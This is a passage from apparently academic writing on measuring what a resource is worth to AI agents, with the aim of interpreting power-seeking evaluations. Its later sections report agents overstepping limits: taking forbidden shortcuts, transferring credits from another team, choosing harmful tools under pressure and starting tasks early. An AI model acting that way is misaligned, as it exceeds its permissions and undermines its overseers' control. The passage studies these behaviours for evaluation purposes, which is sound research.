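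To measure the worth of a resource where exact planning is impossible, an experimenter has to estimate the best achievable value both with and without the resource. Several methods give such estimates, and they err in different ways.

### Smaller models and shorter searches

One option is to build a smaller model of the economy, with only the variables that seem to matter, and solve it exactly. The three-state GPU example is a model of this kind for a real cluster. The modeller has to know which details matter, and the estimate can be too high or too low. When the queue granted only one request in ten, the gain from requesting the larger machine for the long training run fell from 15.3 to 3.8. A modeller who left out the queue would have overestimated this gain about fourfold.

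If the small model merges states that differ by at most ε in what happens on a single step, counting both the reward and the chances of moving elsewhere, its optimal values are wrong by at most ε/(1−γ). A resource's worth is the difference of two values, so the estimate of it is wrong by at most 2ε/(1−γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2 units of discounted reward. In the earlier key example, the right to fetch the key was worth 1.09 units and holding it from the start was worth 0.11, so a model with this error could usefully estimate the first but not the second. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin et al., 2026) uses a limit of this sort to motivate the design of a planner, but doesn't estimate ε for it.

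Designers can also build a sandbox that splits into small parts. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) simulates an electronics importer that orders stock for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, change at random regardless of what the agent does. Leaving aside how long each has lasted, the conditions can combine in 3,840 ways, but because they are independent, a program can track each one's probabilities separately, using only 24 numbers in total.

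A planner can also search forwards from the current state. It copies the simulator, tries each action, then each action after that, and takes the first action of the best path it finds. The experimenter must be able to save and restore the simulator, and the number of simulated steps grows quickly with search depth. With four candidate actions per step, a search three steps deep simulates 84 steps for one decision, and a search ten steps deep simulates about 1.4 million.

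A search that stops early undervalues anything whose benefits come late. For the long training run, a search that counts only the first two rewards values staying at 1.9 and requesting the larger machine at 1, so it never makes the request. If it counts three rewards, the values are 2.71 and 3.43, so it requests the machine. Most searches therefore add an estimate of each final position's value, and any error in that estimate carries over into the value they give the resource. Deb and Krishnan's planner samples about 200 possible futures each week and tests a short list of actions against all of them. It assumes a simple ordering rule for later weeks, so it would assign little value to a resource that only a cleverer later plan could use.

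In Holt and colleagues' planner, a language model simulates each next step and estimates the value of the positions where the search stops. This makes search possible in environments that have no available simulator. The resulting estimate of a resource's worth depends on the language model's predictions, so it reflects the environment only as far as those predictions are right.

### Learned values, paired runs and fixed rules

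An experimenter can train one network, called a universal value function approximator, to estimate the optimal value of a given state for a given goal, instead of solving each goal separately. Krakovna and colleagues used one to estimate the values of many future tasks at the same time in their gridworlds, where each goal was a state to reach. In a sandbox, the goals would have to be something like task descriptions, and the network would need a lot of experience both with the resource and without it.

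Learned values also tend to be too high, because training repeatedly picks the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate averages 10.5, and with eight such actions the highest averages about 10.99. A tool that adds six actions but no real benefit would therefore seem to be worth about 0.5.

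The most direct way to estimate a resource's worth is to run the same planner in the same environment with and without access to the resource, and subtract the scores. The planner should face the same random events both times, as with the shared reward functions in the POWER calculation. Deb and Krishnan's simulation makes this easy because the random seed fixes every shock and noisy reading for all 26 weeks before the agent acts. In most environments, the agent's choices change what happens next, so the two runs match only partially.

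A paired comparison measures what the resource is worth to the planner being tested. *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) compares many methods for running supply networks and gives only some of them information about future demand. The information most helped stochastic programming, which plans for many possible demand scenarios at once, and rules of thumb that are sensitive to how much demand varies. The same forecast is worth more to a planner that can prepare for several outcomes.

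Fixed expert rules are the substitute for exact planning that needs the least computation. Deb and Krishnan's simplest reference is a base-stock rule, which orders enough each week to bring total stock, including orders in transit, up to a target. The target is μL + zσ√L, where μ is average weekly demand, σ is its typical variation, L is the number of weeks to cover and z sets the safety margin. With μ = 20, σ = 4, L = 4 and z = 1.67, the target is about 93 units.

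A hand-written rule needs only someone who knows the trade to write it, and it gives the same answer whenever the situation is the same. But it can't use a resource its author didn't plan for, so it can undervalue that resource. The base-stock rule always ships by sea, so its costs are the same whether or not air freight is available. Comparing runs of this rule with and without air freight would therefore value air freight at zero, even in a week when a missed sale costs $20 and sending a unit by air costs $15.

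### The worth of a resource to a given planner

These methods measure what the suboptimal version of POWER describes, which uses the policies that an agent knows in place of the optimal ones. Turner and colleagues write it with a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns a policy:

POWER of a state for pol = the average, over goals, of (1−γ) × the value that pol's policy obtains from the next state on

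The average also includes randomness in the policy's actions and in the environment. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

A planner is a program, so an experimenter can obtain pol by running the planner on each goal. No policy does better than an optimal one for any goal, so POWER for a planner is never higher than ordinary POWER.

The worth of a resource has no such limit. With the three equally likely GPU jobs at γ = 0.9, a perfect agent has a POWER of 1.53 in *small* and 1.67 in *large*, a difference of about 0.13. A planner that does not know it can request the larger machine stays in *small*, where its POWER is only 0.67, but its POWER in *large* is still 1.67. Being given the machine is therefore worth 1.00 to this planner, seven and a half times as much as to a perfect agent. A planner that didn't know how to use the larger machine would get nothing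 from it.

Turner and colleagues point out that a limited agent can also gain power by improving its policies. In this example, learning that the request exists raises the planner's POWER in *small* from 0.67 to 1.53, which is most of the gain the machine would bring. An experimenter who sees a large difference between two runs should therefore check whether a better planner would shrink it.

### Why subtracting two scores is not enough

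The average return of any plan an agent could actually follow is a lower bound on the optimal value, so the score of a planner or fixed rule (a planner baseline) is one too. However, the difference between two such lower bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference between the optimal values.

Suppose that an agent runs a simulated shop and can rent a warehouse for a fee of 40 credits. A planner earns 300 without the warehouse and 360 with it, before the fee, so renting seems to gain 20. Two very different situations fit these scores:

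- The planner is bad at running the shop without a warehouse. The best possible results are 350 without it and 370 with it, so renting loses 20.
- The planner is bad at using the warehouse. The best possible results are 300 without it and 400 with it, so renting gains 60.

To settle the matter, the experimenter needs upper bounds too. Let L₀ and U₀ be the lower and upper bounds on the best result without the resource, L₁ and U₁ the bounds with it, and c the cost of acquiring it. Acquiring certainly pays when

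L₁ − c > U₀

because even a mediocre plan with the resource then beats every possible plan without it. Acquiring certainly does not pay when

U₁ − c < L₀

because even an unattainably good plan with the resource then falls short of something the agent can do without it. Otherwise, the bounds leave the question open.

Suppose the shop's value is between 300 and 310 without the warehouse and between 360 and 380 with it. The warehouse is then worth between 360 − 310 = 50 and 380 − 300 = 80 before the fee.

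| Fee | Gain from renting, after the fee | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Between 10 and 40 | Renting pays |
| 65 | Between −15 and 15 | Open |
| 90 | Between −40 and −10 | Renting does not pay |

The range is 30 wide because the bounds are 10 apart without the warehouse and 20 apart with it. A better planner or a tighter upper bound narrows the range. If the planner in the test has to acquire the resource itself, its score already includes the cost, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

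A resource that the agent can ignore never lowers the best achievable value. So if a planner earns less with the warehouse than without it, the planner has failed to find a good plan, and the experimenter can use the score without the warehouse as L₁.

These bounds are averages over random outcomes, so a few runs can only estimate them. Deb and Krishnan average 20 repetitions of their search planner for each seed, and the standard error is 0.2% to 1.8% of the planner's cost. On a score of 360, an error of 1.8% is about 6, which is more than half of the margin of 10 that justified renting at a fee of 40.

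### Upper bounds from relaxed rules and perfect foresight

An experimenter can find an upper bound by removing constraints from the problem and solving the easier version. Removing a constraint cannot make the best result worse, so the easier problem's optimum is at least as high as the real one's. The experimenter might treat goods as divisible, ignore delivery times or assume that cleaning takes no time, until a standard optimisation program can solve the simplified problem exactly. The solution has to be exact, because an approximate one might fall below the real problem's optimum.

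The other common relaxation is perfect foresight. The experimenter samples a complete future, including every shock and every customer, and finds the best plan for someone who knew it in advance. The average value of these plans over many sampled futures is an upper bound on what a planner can achieve without foresight, since a planner who sees the future can always ignore that knowledge. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) notes that this bound can be quite loose.

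An upper bound that assumes knowledge of the future can be loose. Suppose a trader buys stock in the morning at 1 per unit and sells it during the day at 2. Customers want either 0 or 10 units, with equal probability, and leftover stock is worthless. Each unit up to the tenth is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1, so a trader who doesn't know the day's demand can't average more than 0. A trader who does know it buys 10 units on good days and none on bad ones, and averages 5.

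The remedy is to let the planner see the future but subtract a penalty for doing so. The penalty at each step is the estimated advantage of knowing what happens next over knowing only the probabilities. Penalties can be negative, and they average zero for any planner that can't see ahead, so the result is still an upper bound. In the example, the full penalty is the day's profit on the chosen stock minus that stock's average profit of 0, and it lowers the bound to 0, the true optimum. If a poor estimate makes the penalty half what it should be, the trader keeps 5 of the 10 on good days, and the bound is 2.5.

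*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) applies these bounds within a tree search. On the paper's ride-sharing problem, the version without charges is simple to implement and can work quite well, so it is reasonable to try first.

Assuming perfect foresight undervalues information, though. A demand forecast is worth 5 a day to the trader, who could earn nothing without it, but nothing to somebody who already knows the future. The assumption also undervalues spare stock and reserve capacity, because they protect against surprises. The bounds remain valid in these cases but may be too loose to show whether a resource pays. Without charges, U₀ and L₁ are both 5, so they can't show that a forecast pays at any price. With the half charge, U₀ is 2.5, and a forecast that costs less than 2.5 certainly pays.

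Foresight also gives no guaranteed upper bound when the future depends on what the agent does. In some of Barati and Hu's scenarios, customers' goodwill falls by 10% for each period in which stock runs out and recovers by 1% per period, so recovering from one shortage takes about 11 periods. In scenarios without this effect, they use a planner that knows all future demand as their upper reference. When goodwill does change, the planner has to search through plans that each produce different demand and may miss the best one, so they do not treat its score as a certified optimum.

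### Reference policies in simulated businesses

Researchers have built many simulated businesses for language-model agents since 2025, and some include a reference that could serve as a bound. *Business Arena* (2026) describes a trade-off between real markets, which have hidden states and no single correct course of events, and simplified ones, which are easier to score but lose much of what makes business difficult. Most benchmarks with a computed reference are about inventory, where the mathematics is well understood.

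Deb and Krishnan compare several of these benchmarks. According to them, *AIM-Bench* (2025) tests agents in five inventory environments and uses the best decision in hindsight as its reference. *RetailBench* (2026) simulates a supermarket for 180 days, and its reference is a hand-written operating rule that reads data inside the simulator. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tests a standard ordering heuristic, a language model and combinations of the two on 1,320 ordering problems.

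| Source | Reference | Relation to the best achievable value |
|---|---|---|
| *AIM-Bench* | Best decision in hindsight | Upper bound |
| Barati and Hu | Planner that knows future demand | Upper bound, unless demand depends on the agent |
| *RetailBench* | Hand-written rule with access to simulator data | Neither |
| Deb and Krishnan | Base-stock rule and search over sampled futures | Lower bounds |
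| *AI Agents for Inventory Control* | Heuristic, language model and combinations | Lower bounds |

The supermarket rule finished with a net worth of 131,510, compared with 24,351 for the best of the selected language-model runs. The rule's result is a lower bound on the best achievable result for an agent that can read the simulator's data. The best achievable result for an agent that can't might be higher or lower than the rule's, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the extra information and how much from better management.

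Deb and Krishnan designed their search planner to avoid this problem. It uses the same weekly reports as the language model, plus the exact probabilities behind them, which the model receives only as a description. They score each agent on a scale where 0 is the cost of the base-stock rule and 1 is the average cost of the search planner. On one seed, the rule cost $9,101, the planner $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude scored 0.26. They call the planner "a fair reference rather than an optimum", and agents beat it in 33 of the 196 scored runs. On one seed, even the base-stock rule beat it. They leave calculating a perfect-foresight ceiling to future work.

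The search planner's score also can't be used to estimate the worth of everything in its environment. The agent may pay $30 for a briefing on the true state of a shipping canal or $25 for an audit of a supplier. The planner never buys either, so its costs don't reflect what they are worth. To estimate that, a version of the planner that can buy them would have to run on the same seeds.

The best score so far can also be mistaken for the highest possible score. On the benchmark of 1,320 ordering problems, the best published combination of heuristic and language model had a normalised reward of 0.538. Seven months later, *SabreAgent* (2026), which uses language models to design the ordering policy beforehand, reached 0.631. Anyone who had taken 0.538 as the most an agent could achieve without some extra resource would have credited that resource with up to 0.093 of improvement that a better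 policy could achieve without it.

### A rental shop with a fixed calendar rule

*OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) offers a planner baseline in a much richer task. For 200 days, an agent runs a shop that rents out camping and picnic equipment. Outstanding rentals and debts then settle automatically over 14 days. The shop starts with 27 items and 3,000 yuan (CNY), can buy from a catalogue of 46 products, and receives about 1,100 booking requests as well as walk-in customers. Returned equipment needs cleaning before anyone can rent it again. The total purchase cost of equipment owned or on order cannot exceed a fixed limit of 2,141.83 CNY. The score is the final cash plus the resale value of the equipment, minus debts.

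Seven language models each ran the shop once in each of two simulated worlds. Huang and colleagues compared them with a rule called Calendar, which uses only information the agents can also see. It stocks twelve products at fixed prices, with a target of two to ten units each. It accepts a booking if the estimated rent exceeds ordinary cleaning costs and the projected schedule has room, including one day for turnaround. It keeps 500 CNY in reserve beyond what it owes customers, and it stops buying stock in the last 30 decision days.

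| Agent | Gain in world 1 (CNY) | Gain in world 2 (CNY) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 2,460 | 2,653 |
| GPT 6 Luna | 1,237 | 658 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 1,198 | 274 |
| **Calendar** | **1,104** | **1,135** |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 610 | 662 |
| Kimi K3 | 403 | −94 |
| GLM 5.2 | 120 | −582 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −645 | −502 |

Calendar, a simple rule that uses no hidden information, gained about 1,120 CNY on average and beat four of the seven models in both worlds. This is good evidence that those four managed the shop badly. Only Sol beat Calendar in both worlds. Calendar's result is also a lower bound on what was achievable, and Sol's runs raised that bound by more than 1,300 CNY in each world. The comparison includes no upper bound, so it is unknown how much more an ideal agent could gain.

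Calendar's score does not give the worth of any single resource in the shop, such as the right to own more equipment. Every run had the same ceiling, so the scores do not show how a higher one would change them. The code is public, so an experimenter could rerun Calendar with the ceiling raised by 1,000 CNY. But Calendar stops buying a product when it reaches that product's target, so room beyond the targets would not raise its score, even if a more flexible agent could benefit from it.

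A positive result would also be hard to interpret. Suppose Calendar gained 1,600 CNY in the first world with the higher ceiling. The higher ceiling would then be worth about 500 CNY to Calendar, but this would not show that a capable agent needs it, because Sol gained 2,460 CNY in that world under the original ceiling.

Huang and colleagues report two other figures that come closer to a price. The first is net rental income per 100 CNY of equipment held for one day, which was about 1.38 CNY for Sol. At that rate, another 1,000 CNY of equipment held for 200 days would bring in roughly 2,760 CNY, more than Sol's whole gain for the season. This rate is an average over all the equipment and leaves out losses on resale. The next item a shop buys probably earns less than the ones it chose first, so the average is likely to overstate what a higher ceiling is worth.

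The second figure comes from a small experiment on recorded runs. Agents can limit how many units of a product walk-in customers may occupy, to protect later bookings. On 40 days in each run, the researchers raised one such limit by one unit and replayed the day with the same customers and stock. They checked that the extra rental would leave enough equipment for existing bookings, with a safety margin of one, three or seven days. In Luna's first world, the average gain per sampled day was 2.19 CNY with a one-day margin, 1.56 CNY with three days and 0.67 CNY with seven.

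The estimated value of one more unit depends heavily on how cautious the experimenter is about late returns and slow cleaning. It also depends on the equipment the agent already has and the limits it has set. Huang and colleagues caution that the replay doesn't follow the agent's later decisions, and that adding up the daily gains doesn't give the gain for the season.

Comparing models doesn't show what equipment is worth either. DeepSeek spent more on equipment than Sol in both worlds, even after resale, and ended with less than the shop was worth at the start. The extra equipment may not be to blame, because DeepSeek also promised equipment that was still being cleaned and paid much more compensation to customers. The equipment might have been useful to a model that managed the shop better, or might even have limited DeepSeek's losses. Running DeepSeek again with the additional purchases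 barred would show whether they more likely helped or hurt.

Estimating a resource's worth this way would take many runs. Luna beat Calendar by 134 CNY in one world and trailed it by 478 CNY in the other, so one run in each of two worlds would not be enough to reliably detect a resource worth a few hundred CNY to Luna. Calendar is steadier, with results only 32 CNY apart, and takes little enough compute to run in hundreds of worlds. Sol would give a better lower bound, but it used between 215 and 305 million input tokens per season.

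## Judging an agent's behaviour against the computed worth

An experimenter can compare what the agent did with the resource's computed access value for the assigned task, or with bounds that show whether that value is above zero. If the access value is positive, every optimal plan acquires the resource in at least some circumstances. If it is zero, the agent gains nothing by acquiring the resource and may lose something. In the GPU example at γ = 0.9, the larger machine is worth 15.3 for the long training run and nothing for the short script. The agent may or may not request it in each job, which gives four cases.

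| | Acquiring pays | Acquiring does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent acquires** | Fits competent work on the task | Points to a mistake or to a goal outside the task |
| **The agent does not acquire** | Points to poor planning, a missing skill or restraint | Fits competent work, and is hardly evidence of restraint |

An agent that acquires a resource worth having may be planning well, or it may simply take everything within reach. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) shows how easily a test can miss the difference. It contains tasks where an agent should pay to escalate, for example to a more expensive model, and tasks where cheap evidence is enough. Two scripted controls that had the answers and always escalated succeeded on 76.3% and 73.0% of all tasks, but on only 12.2% and 0.0% of those where saving was right. The benchmark therefore scores an agent by the lower of its scores on the two groups.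 Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored highest among the language models, with 54% on the escalation group and 96% on the saving group. It looks more likely to spend too little than too much, although some of its failures on the escalation tasks may have nothing to do with spending.

The opposite corner of the table, where the agent leaves a useless resource alone, is the least informative, because even an agent with a strong preference for acquiring resources might skip one that would slow it down.

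### A key that opens nothing

An agent that takes a useless resource may want it, or may be wrong about what it does. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, through small mazes and compared its moves with the shortest path to a goal square. They could therefore be certain whether a key was useful:

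- When a locked door blocked the way, the agent picked up the key in all 100 runs.
- When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.
- When two paths were equally short and the key lay on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. An agent choosing between the paths at random would do so about half the time.

In the two mazes without a door, the key's access value is zero. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't fully suppress this association to focus on its assigned task. This would be a habit learned in training and need not involve any plan to use the key.

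They also tested whether the agent had a wrong model of the environment, using ordinary mazes without keys. They trained a small network to decode, from the model's internal activations, how the model represented each cell, and then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Some of this agreement is chance, because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid, so many errors would be right even on a random map. The share was 88.4% in fairly open grids and 37.4% in the most maze-like ones. Changing the activations at a single layer didn't reliably change the agent's moves, so it isn't certain that the agent acts on the decoded map. Still, a substantial part of the seemingly aimless behaviour may be sensible given an inaccurate map of the maze.

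### When an agent leaves something valuable alone

An agent that passes up a resource worth acquiring may be showing restraint or planning badly. Or it may not have noticed the resource, may lack the skill to use it, or may have learned in training to avoid anything that resembles misuse.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with explicit payoffs in which the model qwen-plus chose a set of tools for each of 67 tasks, given the tools' costs. Its choices were sufficient for only 39% of the tasks in one setting and 31% in another. Its average payoffs were 0.024 and −0.121, compared with 0.400 and 0.331 for the paper's own selection method. Nothing prohibited the tools, so restraint is an unlikely explanation for the low payoffs. However, the result comes from a single model with a single prompt, and the paper offers it only as a point of reference.

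One way to tell whether an agent misjudges a resource or has trouble acting on its judgement is to pose the same choice in plainer terms. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) does this for reusable tools, which require a fixed investment up front and are worthwhile only if the agent uses them again. Four frontier models allocated a fixed budget almost optimally when the problem was an abstract text exercise, but all four failed when they had to write the tools as scripts. Three failed even when the scripts didn't count. GPT-5.6 Sol remained selective in that condition and failed only when it had to construct the scripts in full. A fixed liking or dislike for tools would not explain why the same models do well in one version and badly in another. More likely, they can apply the rule but lose track of it while writing the code.

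Caution can also depend on superficial features. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, gave agents a safe tool and a harmful tool and told them both would achieve the same result. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% for choosing the harmful tool. When that tool had a harmless name, the score rose to 59.3%, although the tool's function and the warnings about it were the same. The tool's worth didn't change with its name, so it can't explain the difference. An agent that avoids a valuable resource because of an alarming name may take an equally forbidden one with a harmless-sounding name.

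### The assigned task and the average over goals

A resource can be useless for the assigned task and still valuable for most of the tasks an agent might get. The larger machine is worth nothing to the short script, but its average access value over the three GPU jobs is 7.8. An experimenter would classify the request as a mistake if they considered only the assigned task, but as sensible if they considered only the average. Reporting both values makes the interpretation more precise.

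If an agent acquires something that has no value by either measure, the most likely explanations are that it has a wrong model of the environment or is attracted to the object itself, as with the key in a maze without doors. If the resource is worthless for the task but valuable on average, the agent may also be hedging against later tasks, or it may have learned a general preference for resources because they were so often useful in training. These explanations are inferred from what the two measures mean, and none of the studies in this section measured both.

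We can calculate whether hedging is reasonable. Suppose the agent has the short script now, and a long training run will arrive in five steps with probability p. Requesting the machine now loses 0.9. Having the machine when the long run arrives is better than requesting it then by the holding value of 4.7, which is worth 4.7 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 2.78 today. The early request is therefore worthwhile only if p is above about 32%. If the queue will have closed by then, the long run is worth 30 with the machine and 10 without it. The difference of 20 is worth about 11.8 today, so the early request is worthwhile if p is above about 8%.

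An experimenter could test whether the agent is hedging by telling it that the sandbox closes after the script, or that it can request the machine at any time. Either message should make a hedging agent less likely to request the machine early, whereas an agent with a general taste for resources would have no reason to change. The result would be ambiguous if the agent didn't believe the message.

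For this purpose, the average should cover tasks the agent could plausibly receive in the same deployment, because it makes sense to hedge only against those.

### Regret and the skills an agent has shown

The four cases do not separate large mistakes from small ones. Regret measures the size of a mistake as the gap between the best achievable value and the value the agent obtained. In the long training run, an agent that never requests the larger machine has a regret of 15.3, and one that requests it after five steps has a regret of about 6.3, even though the late request would count in the log as a worthwhile acquisition. An agent that requests the larger machine for the short script has a regret of 0.9. In these examples, acquiring too much is therefore a much smaller error than acquiring too little.

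Regret compares the agent with a perfect planner, so it combines what the agent couldn't do with what it didn't bother to do. The distinction matters because many agents are poor managers. In Huang and colleagues' rental shop, a fixed calendar rule beat four of seven language models in both worlds. If one of those four bought equipment it had no use for, bad management would be a better first guess than greed.

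Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by judging a model against what it could have achieved with the skills it has shown elsewhere. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

where R is the agent's average return on the task, R₀ is the return of an agent that acts at random, and R\* is the best return possible with the agent's own level of skill. A score of 1 means that the agent used its skills fully, even if it did the task imperfectly, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean that the experimenter had underestimated its skills.

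The difficult part is estimating R\*, which Everitt and colleagues do by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so the model should measure each block several times. In a separate test, the model only estimates the height of one block. The researchers record its errors, then simulate an agent that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The simulated agent's average tower height is R\*.

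Suppose there are three blocks of 6, 8 and 9 cm. The best two-block tower is 17 cm high, and a random pair averages 15.33 cm. If the model can measure well enough to find the best pair 80% of the time, and would otherwise choose the 15 cm pair, R\* is 16.6 cm. A model that actually averages 16 cm has a regret of 1 cm. Lack of skill accounts for 0.4 cm of this, and the other 0.6 cm comes from skill the model has but didn't use. Its goal-directedness is its gain over a random pair divided by the gain its skill allows, which is 0.67/1.27, or about 0.53.

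In March and April 2025, they tested eight models with three, four and five blocks, 30 times each. Most were not fully goal-directed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the length of the conversation didn't explain the drop. Measurements are a resource too, and these models gathered too few. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but did not raise them to R\*.

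This supports an explanation other than inability, but doesn't settle which one. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring carefully. The method measures only how well an agent pursues the goal in the prompt, not any goals it acquired in training. It also assumes that a small test demands less effort than the full task. If a model was careless in the small tests too, R\* is too low and the model looks more diligent than it is. Everitt and colleagues could not include reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

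The same correction can be applied to the worth of a resource. If separate tests show that an agent sets up its jobs so badly on the larger machine that it gets 1.2 units of work per step there instead of 3, then for that agent sending the request is worth 10.72 and staying is worth 10. Its regret for staying falls from 15.3 to 0.72, which makes staying a minor mistake. Everitt and colleagues' ratio is less suitable here because it uses random behaviour as its zero point, and random behaviour does well when a single command acquires the resource. An agent that sends the request at random on half of its steps soon has the larger machine, and its behaviour is worth 23.9 in the original example. The agent that stays would score −10, which exaggerates a small oversight in the tests and would look catastrophic in the log. Regret in units of reward, with and without the correction for skill, is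 easier to interpret.

### What a rate means when the worth is unknown

Most studies of power-seeking report how often agents acquire things, but the same rate can reflect good or bad judgment. Suppose agents acquire extra resources in 20 of 1,000 tasks, a rate of 2%. If the resources were worth acquiring in exactly those 20 tasks, the agents judged perfectly. If they were never worth acquiring, all 20 acquisitions were mistakes or worse. If they were worth acquiring in 500 tasks, the agents missed nearly every opportunity.

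*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven frontier models as administrators of a sandboxed Linux machine. Each model did ten runs under each of four conditions, and each run consisted of ten tasks in one continuous conversation, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The conditions varied whether the prompt threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and whether the prompt announced that reviewers would look for shortcuts. A language model judged the logs and flagged 51 tasks (1.82%) as power-seeking. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these flags, which leaves 1.43%. The judge's figure for resource acquisition was 0.87%.

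That last figure is probably an average score rather than a share of tasks. The figure for another category, modifying the environment, is 2.38%, which is higher than the overall rate that is supposed to cover all five categories. The reviewers also checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed as harmless. They found no errors in the first 51 or in the further cases they checked, and assumed that the judge was right about the rest. A clean sample of 51 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5.7%, or some 157 missed cases. The further cases lower this limit, but Azarm and colleagues don't say how many there were.

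By their definition, which refers to worth, an agent seeks power when it acquires more than the task needs. They describe measuring the gap between what the agent acquired and the "minimum necessary", but in practice the judge decided from the log what the task required. They chose tasks in which the ordinary route was sufficient. They described power-seeking as advantageous but didn't calculate the advantage. If it was small, the low rate of power-seeking is weak evidence of restraint. In a separate check, the judge flagged all 40 runs in which the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power. This is evidence that the judge can recognise blatant cases, but it doesn't show whether the ordinary tasks gave agents a reason to seek power.

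The setup also let the models prepare for later tasks. They could see the names of all ten tasks from the start, and the machine kept its files from one task to the next, so a tool installed during the third task might be useful in the seventh. The judge looked for actions that the current task didn't strictly require, so it could flag sensible preparation as well as real excess. Gemini 2.5 Pro went further and started queued tasks before it received their instructions, guessing what they were. Azarm and colleagues regard some of this as hallucination rather than power-seeking, but the model accounts for about 22 of the 40 cases that remained after review.

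Tasks in which a model took 16 to 20 turns had a flag rate of 8.7%, compared with 1.0% for tasks with five turns or fewer. Extra access may be worth more when a task is hard, or confused models may do more odd things. Computing the value of extra access for easy and hard tasks would help decide between these explanations.

### Comparing conditions that differ in worth

When researchers have not computed the worth, comparing matched conditions is more informative than reporting a single rate. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. This rate averages over eight versions of each task, including some where the shortcut was useless and some where it was indispensable, so a different mix would have produced a different rate. The separate versions are easier to interpret, and the table gives their counts out of 210 runs each, some of which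 follow from the differences the researchers report.

| Rule on the shortcut | Worth of the shortcut | Official route | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Useful | Open | 4 |
| Vague | Useful | Open | 14 |
| Permitted | Useful | Open | 17 |
| Permitted | Useless | Open | 1 |
| Forbidden | Indispensable | Blocked | 37 |

An agent with a general preference for acquiring resources should take a shortcut that is permitted but useless, since nothing would discourage it. Agents did so in one of 210 such runs, which is fairly good evidence against such a preference, at least for these shortcuts and these ten models. The audit also gives evidence against it, since in 83 of the 86 cases the log supported the reading that the agent took the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first.

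When the official route was blocked, the worth of the shortcut is known without calculation, because it was the only way to complete the task. Agents did not take it in 173 of 210 runs. Some may have been unable to find or use it, but that explanation is less likely in one version of a budget task. With 500 credits missing, GLM-5.1 transferred them from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. GPT-5.5 went without credits that it needed to finish the task and that a comparable agent had been able to get, which is about as close to observed restraint as a single run can come.

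Worth alone doesn't determine what these agents do, since their behaviour can also change when the rule becomes more prominent and the worth stays fixed. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, which had produced 57 of the 86 cases, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did writing the limit into the prompt or offering an approved way to report the obstacle.

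The method is weaker when the worth changes during a run. In Sehwag and colleagues' benchmark, the safe tool always returns an error attributed to the system behind it. The instructions describe the two tools as equivalent, so the harmful one is worth nothing extra at the start. After five errors in a row, an agent that began with no idea how reliable the safe tool is would put the chance that the next call works at 1 in 7. By then, the harmful tool is worth a good deal more for the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 79.0% under pressure therefore reflects both its willingness to do harm and a growing incentive that nobody measured.

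*Propensity Inference* (2026) estimates how much each of 12 changes to the environment raises or lowers the odds of unsanctioned behaviour, rather than how often models misbehave. Six of the changes are strategic, meaning roughly that they alter the agent's reasons to misbehave. More capable models responded more strongly to conflicts between goals. A response to a strategic change is consistent with an agent that weighs what an action is worth, but an odds ratio doesn't show whether the agent weighed it correctly.

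### Stated preferences and a fitted value

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models many choices between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. To test whether models value some states as a means to others, they built 20 small Markov processes, each with two starting states and two final ones. One starting state might lead to the good ending with 70% probability and the other with 20%.

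If a model assigns 1 to the good ending and 0 to the bad one, consistent planning implies values of 0.7 and 0.2 for the two starting states. Mazeika and colleagues searched for the rewards on the two endings that best reproduce all four of the model's utilities, and called the remaining mismatch the instrumentality loss. Larger models had a lower loss. The loss stayed high when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so adjusting two rewards to match four utilities does not guarantee a good fit.

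Fitting a function to a model's preferences comes closer to a computed worth than counting flagged actions does, because the function gives a number for being in one starting state rather than the other. But that number comes from the model's own preferences. It can show that the model's values are consistent, but not that the model is right about what a resource would achieve in a given environment. The processes also contain no actions, so the model never has to give anything up to reach the better starting state. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences might still acquire far too many resources if it underestimated what acquiring them would take.

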